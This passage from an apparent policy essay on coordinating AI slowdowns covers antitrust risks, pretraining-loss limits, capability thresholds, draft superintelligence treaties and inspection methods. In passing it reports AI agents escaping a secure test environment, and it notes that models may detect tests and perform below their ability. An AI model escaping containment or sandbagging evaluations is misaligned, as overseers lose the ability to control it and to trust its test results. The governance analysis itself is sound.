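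Sam Altman's position was less structured. Shortly before the essay appeared, he told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). He hoped rivals would follow, according to the headline of Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. He accepted that the shift would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News. Read literally, that is an unconditional promise to be careful, along with a hope that competitors will do the same.

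The pauses that followed are better evidence than the statements, because they delayed the companies' work. Scribner reports that both companies had already halted some development over safety concerns before September and resumed after adding safeguards. In late September, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment, according to a headline on the page of Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In late November, Anthropic delayed starting to train its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

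Six weeks is a short delay. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete grows by about 30% in that time. A short delay could still matter if the developer used it to fix a known fault, but here the company that wants to resume also decides when resuming is safe.

Six AI firms signed the White House accord of 29 September with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and Basu summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making it binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

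### Why "I will if you will" may be illegal

American competition law makes a conditional commitment between companies risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks like one.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that a coordinated slowdown gives customers less for their money, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation.

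A court may decide that public expressions of support are not an agreement. If it decides they are, the companies cannot count on safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate the companies' talks or "at least enable" them. Companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, since a common limit could protect today's leaders from newcomers. But without the exemption, each company must either slow down alone or not slow down.

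A law would avoid the difficulty, because companies that obey the same rule have not made a deal with each other. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks including loss of control and automated AI research, and for the government to be able to block dangerous models.

### Measuring where to stop

Companies that want to slow down together have to agree on what they are slowing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. He also disclosed OpenAI's own figures, although he knew they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

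Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve and its objections. Kaplan's first objection, which Pachocki had anticipated, is that the measure misses progress made after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward. OpenAI's models show how much this later progress matters. The scores below, reported by Faisal, come from Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index.

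| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

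Developers could also cheat by raising a model's perplexity without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in real text, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

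Another difficulty is that companies can continue research while training is limited. A company that spends a year at the limit improving its methods can apply all those improvements as soon as the limit lifts. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and add that rivals could steal the unused methods in the meantime. They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it gains time and the parties could improve the standard later.

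Kaplan would track pretraining loss alongside a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Each measure covers something the others miss, but a rule with more measures gives companies more to argue about. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree, and reports that Altman has briefed his staff on three proposals the industry has discussed.

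### Thresholds as triggers

A capability threshold is another kind of conditional commitment, in which a test result triggers the duty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that some developers name dangerous abilities in advance and decide how test results will affect whether they develop or release a model.

As in the five-developer example, a fair rule is easier to agree on in advance. Before anyone has crossed the threshold, no company knows whether it will be the first that has to stop, so each has some reason to accept a fair rule. Once a company has crossed it, that company has a valuable model to lose and will fight over the details.

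An agreement between states would have to specify who tests models, what a flagged result requires, and when work can resume. If five in every 100 new models were dangerous, a test that flagged 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones would flag, on average, 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones. About two thirds of the developers ordered to stop would therefore have safe models. If the flagged models were retested using a second test with the same error rates but independent mistakes, about four dangerous models and one safe one would still be flagged. This favours a short automatic hold followed by a retest, with a longer halt only if both tests flag the model.

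Developers could dispute a result by arguing that the task was unrealistic or that the safeguards would work in practice. They could also understate a model's abilities by testing it without the tools that make it effective or giving it too few attempts. The model itself might detect the test and perform below its ability. The tester should therefore choose the conditions and have access to the model without its safeguards.

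A related trick is for a company to relabel its work. Westover and Sheffield (2026) address this in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want to limit the computing power that companies spend on improving AI. They accept that their definition of capabilities research will sometimes include harmless work, because they think it worse to let real capabilities research escape the limit.

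Tests are also becoming less able to show that a model is safe. Failing a hard task is some evidence that a model's abilities are limited, but if the model passes every test, evaluators know only that its limit is higher than the tests can measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that the companies' safety policies rely on such upper bounds to justify releasing models. A treaty therefore has to settle what happens when tests can no longer establish one. If the developer may continue until somebody proves danger, the trigger becomes weaker as models improve.

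Governments can act without a trigger. Scribner reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and later let one return in a limited form with added safeguards. The department acted quickly, but a foreign government has no reason to expect it to treat every American company the same way.

### Draft treaties to halt superintelligence

Some researchers think thresholds and voluntary slowdowns are too unreliable, and have drafted treaties to stop development outright. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades.

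In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". His group's longer plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years while states built institutions to control it. In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a milder design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would pause development only if evaluators found the risk unacceptable.

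| Proposal | Members | Limit | Enforcement | When a halt begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | A coalition led by the United States and China | Training above 10^24 operations, and research towards superintelligence | Chip monitoring, with sabotage or military force against violators as a last resort | When the agreement takes effect |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | States acting at home first, then through a treaty | Superintelligence, for 20 years | National licensing, then an international commission | At once |
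| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | States with a network of AI safety institutes | Models above a computing threshold, if audits find unacceptable risk | The institutes could order a pause | When an audit finds the risk |

Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 20 times the limit of 10^24 operations to train GPT-4 in 2022. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence requires, and because training methods keep improving. Their draft would stop further progress but let people keep using existing models.

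Miotti's case for acting at once is strongest if the next serious accident might be unrecoverable, since a trigger is useless if nobody survives to respond to it. It is weaker if dangerous abilities appear gradually and testers can spot them in time. The two approaches also differ in political support. A government that puts the chance of extinction at 1% might accept a pause that begins only after a bad audit, but it has much less reason to accept a 20-year ban today.

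If a treaty took effect only once both the United States and China had ratified it, each could sign without fearing that the other would stay outside. If the next country to reach the frontier were not yet a member, the treaty's members could refuse to sell it advanced chips until it joined.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, but Scribner lists a permanent ban on superintelligence among the proposals before Congress.

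### Objections to a halt

Critics object that a state could sign a treaty and continue training AI in secret. This would be harder for larger projects. One with 100,000 H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022, would need as much electricity as a small city and would be hard to hide, but one with 1,000 could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 1,000 of them reach 10^24 operations in about a month, while 16 need five years. Scher and colleagues therefore want states to register and monitor every cluster larger than 16 such chips.

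Improving algorithms make that smaller project more dangerous every year. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two thirds annually, then after four years 10^24 operations would achieve what once took about 8 × 10^25, several times the estimated amount used to train GPT-4. Rules written in 2025 are already becoming outdated. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computing power to train than the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53.

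Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting research that advances towards superintelligence, as well as large training runs. This would close the gap in principle, but it would be hard to enforce because inspectors would have to police ideas, which researchers can develop on small machines and share in conversation. The ban would also restrict scientists who had no dangerous purpose. Lowering the computing limit over time would be easier to enforce, but it would restrict more and more harmless work.

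Supporters of a halt respond to the objection that it would delay cures by arguing that existing models and specialised systems could still produce many of them. This only partly answers the objection, because specialised systems can also be large. ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train and would have needed an exemption.

Other critics fear the power that a halt would create, because whoever grants exemptions would decide who may build the most valuable technology in the world. The objection is strongest against plans that reserve advanced research for a single international laboratory, such as the 2023 proposal by Miotti and two co-authors. A ban that applies to everyone, including the governments enforcing it, would concentrate less power. It would still need inspectors with access to everyone's data centres, and states would have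 to trust that intelligence services were not using the inspectors as cover.

### What inspectors could detect

No single method of verification is enough for AI.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Large stocks of AI chips, and purchases that do not match declared sites | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing |
| Data-centre inspection | The number of chips, their power use and possibly the kind of work they do | Undeclared sites, and training disguised as other work |
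| Outside assessors | Unreleased models, new training methods and broken promises | Whatever the company conceals, and other companies |
| Incident reports | Failures that somebody noticed | Failures that nobody noticed or wanted to report |

Counting chips is the most promising starting point, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. But many chips already lack a complete record. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. A treaty would have to begin with an inventory, and each side would suspect that the other's was incomplete.

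Inspectors at a declared data centre also need to know whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the fingerprints match. In principle, this could expose a false declaration without revealing everything about the model. Nobody has shown that it works across a large data centre whose owner is determined to cheat, and both sides would have to trust the chips that save the fingerprints.

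Assessors inside a company can find things that counting chips would not reveal, such as an algorithm that makes training much cheaper. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they monitor how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Monitoring computing power would help verify a slowdown, because a company that claimed to have moved resources from capabilities to safety would have to show where they went.

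Confidentiality limits what assessors can prove to others. When Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence from its October assessment, METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That may be enough for American readers who trust METR, but a Chinese official would be relying on an American organisation's account of evidence that an American company had withheld, and would probably want their own assessors.

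Incident reports require few resources, and governments could exchange them through the US-China channel. Parties cannot treat a lack of reports as proof of compliance, because a developer hiding a forbidden project will not report its accidents. Protecting whistleblowers helps reveal such projects.

### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspections

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that there are grounds for confidence because governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. The record of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Üzümcü used to head, supports this up to a point. Its inspectors have verified the destruction of every stockpile that its members declared.

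Undeclared weapons have been a harder problem. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet international investigators held its government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017. The treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member ever has. A right to inspect deters little if governments find it too provocative to use. An AI treaty might do better with frequent random visits, because choosing a site at random doesn't imply an accusation.

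Nuclear inspectors similarly learned in Iraq that checking declared sites is not enough. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared while it worked on a bomb elsewhere, sometimes in nearby buildings. After the war, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for traces of undeclared work. Uranium leaves such traces, but a stolen or secretly trained AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, so inspectors can monitor chips more easily than models.

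Arms inspectors have also found ways to check a limit without seeing every secret. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and could scan departing railcars for banned missiles. Soviet inspectors did similar work in Utah. Embedded assessors at AI companies have a comparable role, but so far none come from a rival state.

Verification can be effective without catching every violation. Paul Nitze, who negotiated that treaty for the United States, considered it effective if one side could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. For nuclear missiles, that could take months or years. An AI project that was close to automating its own research might leave much less time, so an AI agreement would need limits set well short of the danger and inspectors who worked continuously.

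States can test verification methods before they agree on any limit. In 1974 the American and Soviet governments signed a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how to verify it. In 1988 their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, using instruments that both sides could examine, and the treaty took effect two years later. The United States and China could run a similar trial at one data centre each, with old chips and a harmless model.
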